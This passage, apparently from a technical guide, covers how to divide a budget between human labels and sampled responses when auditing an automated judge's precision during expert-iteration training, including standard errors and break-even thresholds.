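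Most of the last 120 labels should go to the responses that passed the second check, because their expected precision of 81% is just above the break-even point of 80%. Eighty labels would give a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to detect a judge that performs much worse than expected but not to distinguish 81% from 80%. If the measured precision is clearly below 80%, the developer can drop these responses and still train on about 1,600 responses to easier problems, of which nearly 98% are correct.

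The balance between labels and draws depends on how much of the budget each one uses. If a label took 200 units, the 420 labels alone would exceed the budget, and the developer would do better to draw eight responses per problem and use the rest of the budget for a smaller audit. In later rounds of expert iteration, the previous round's pass counts can replace much of the pilot, as Bae suggests for repeated runs on the same problems. The new model's accepted responses still need the fresh labels described earlier.
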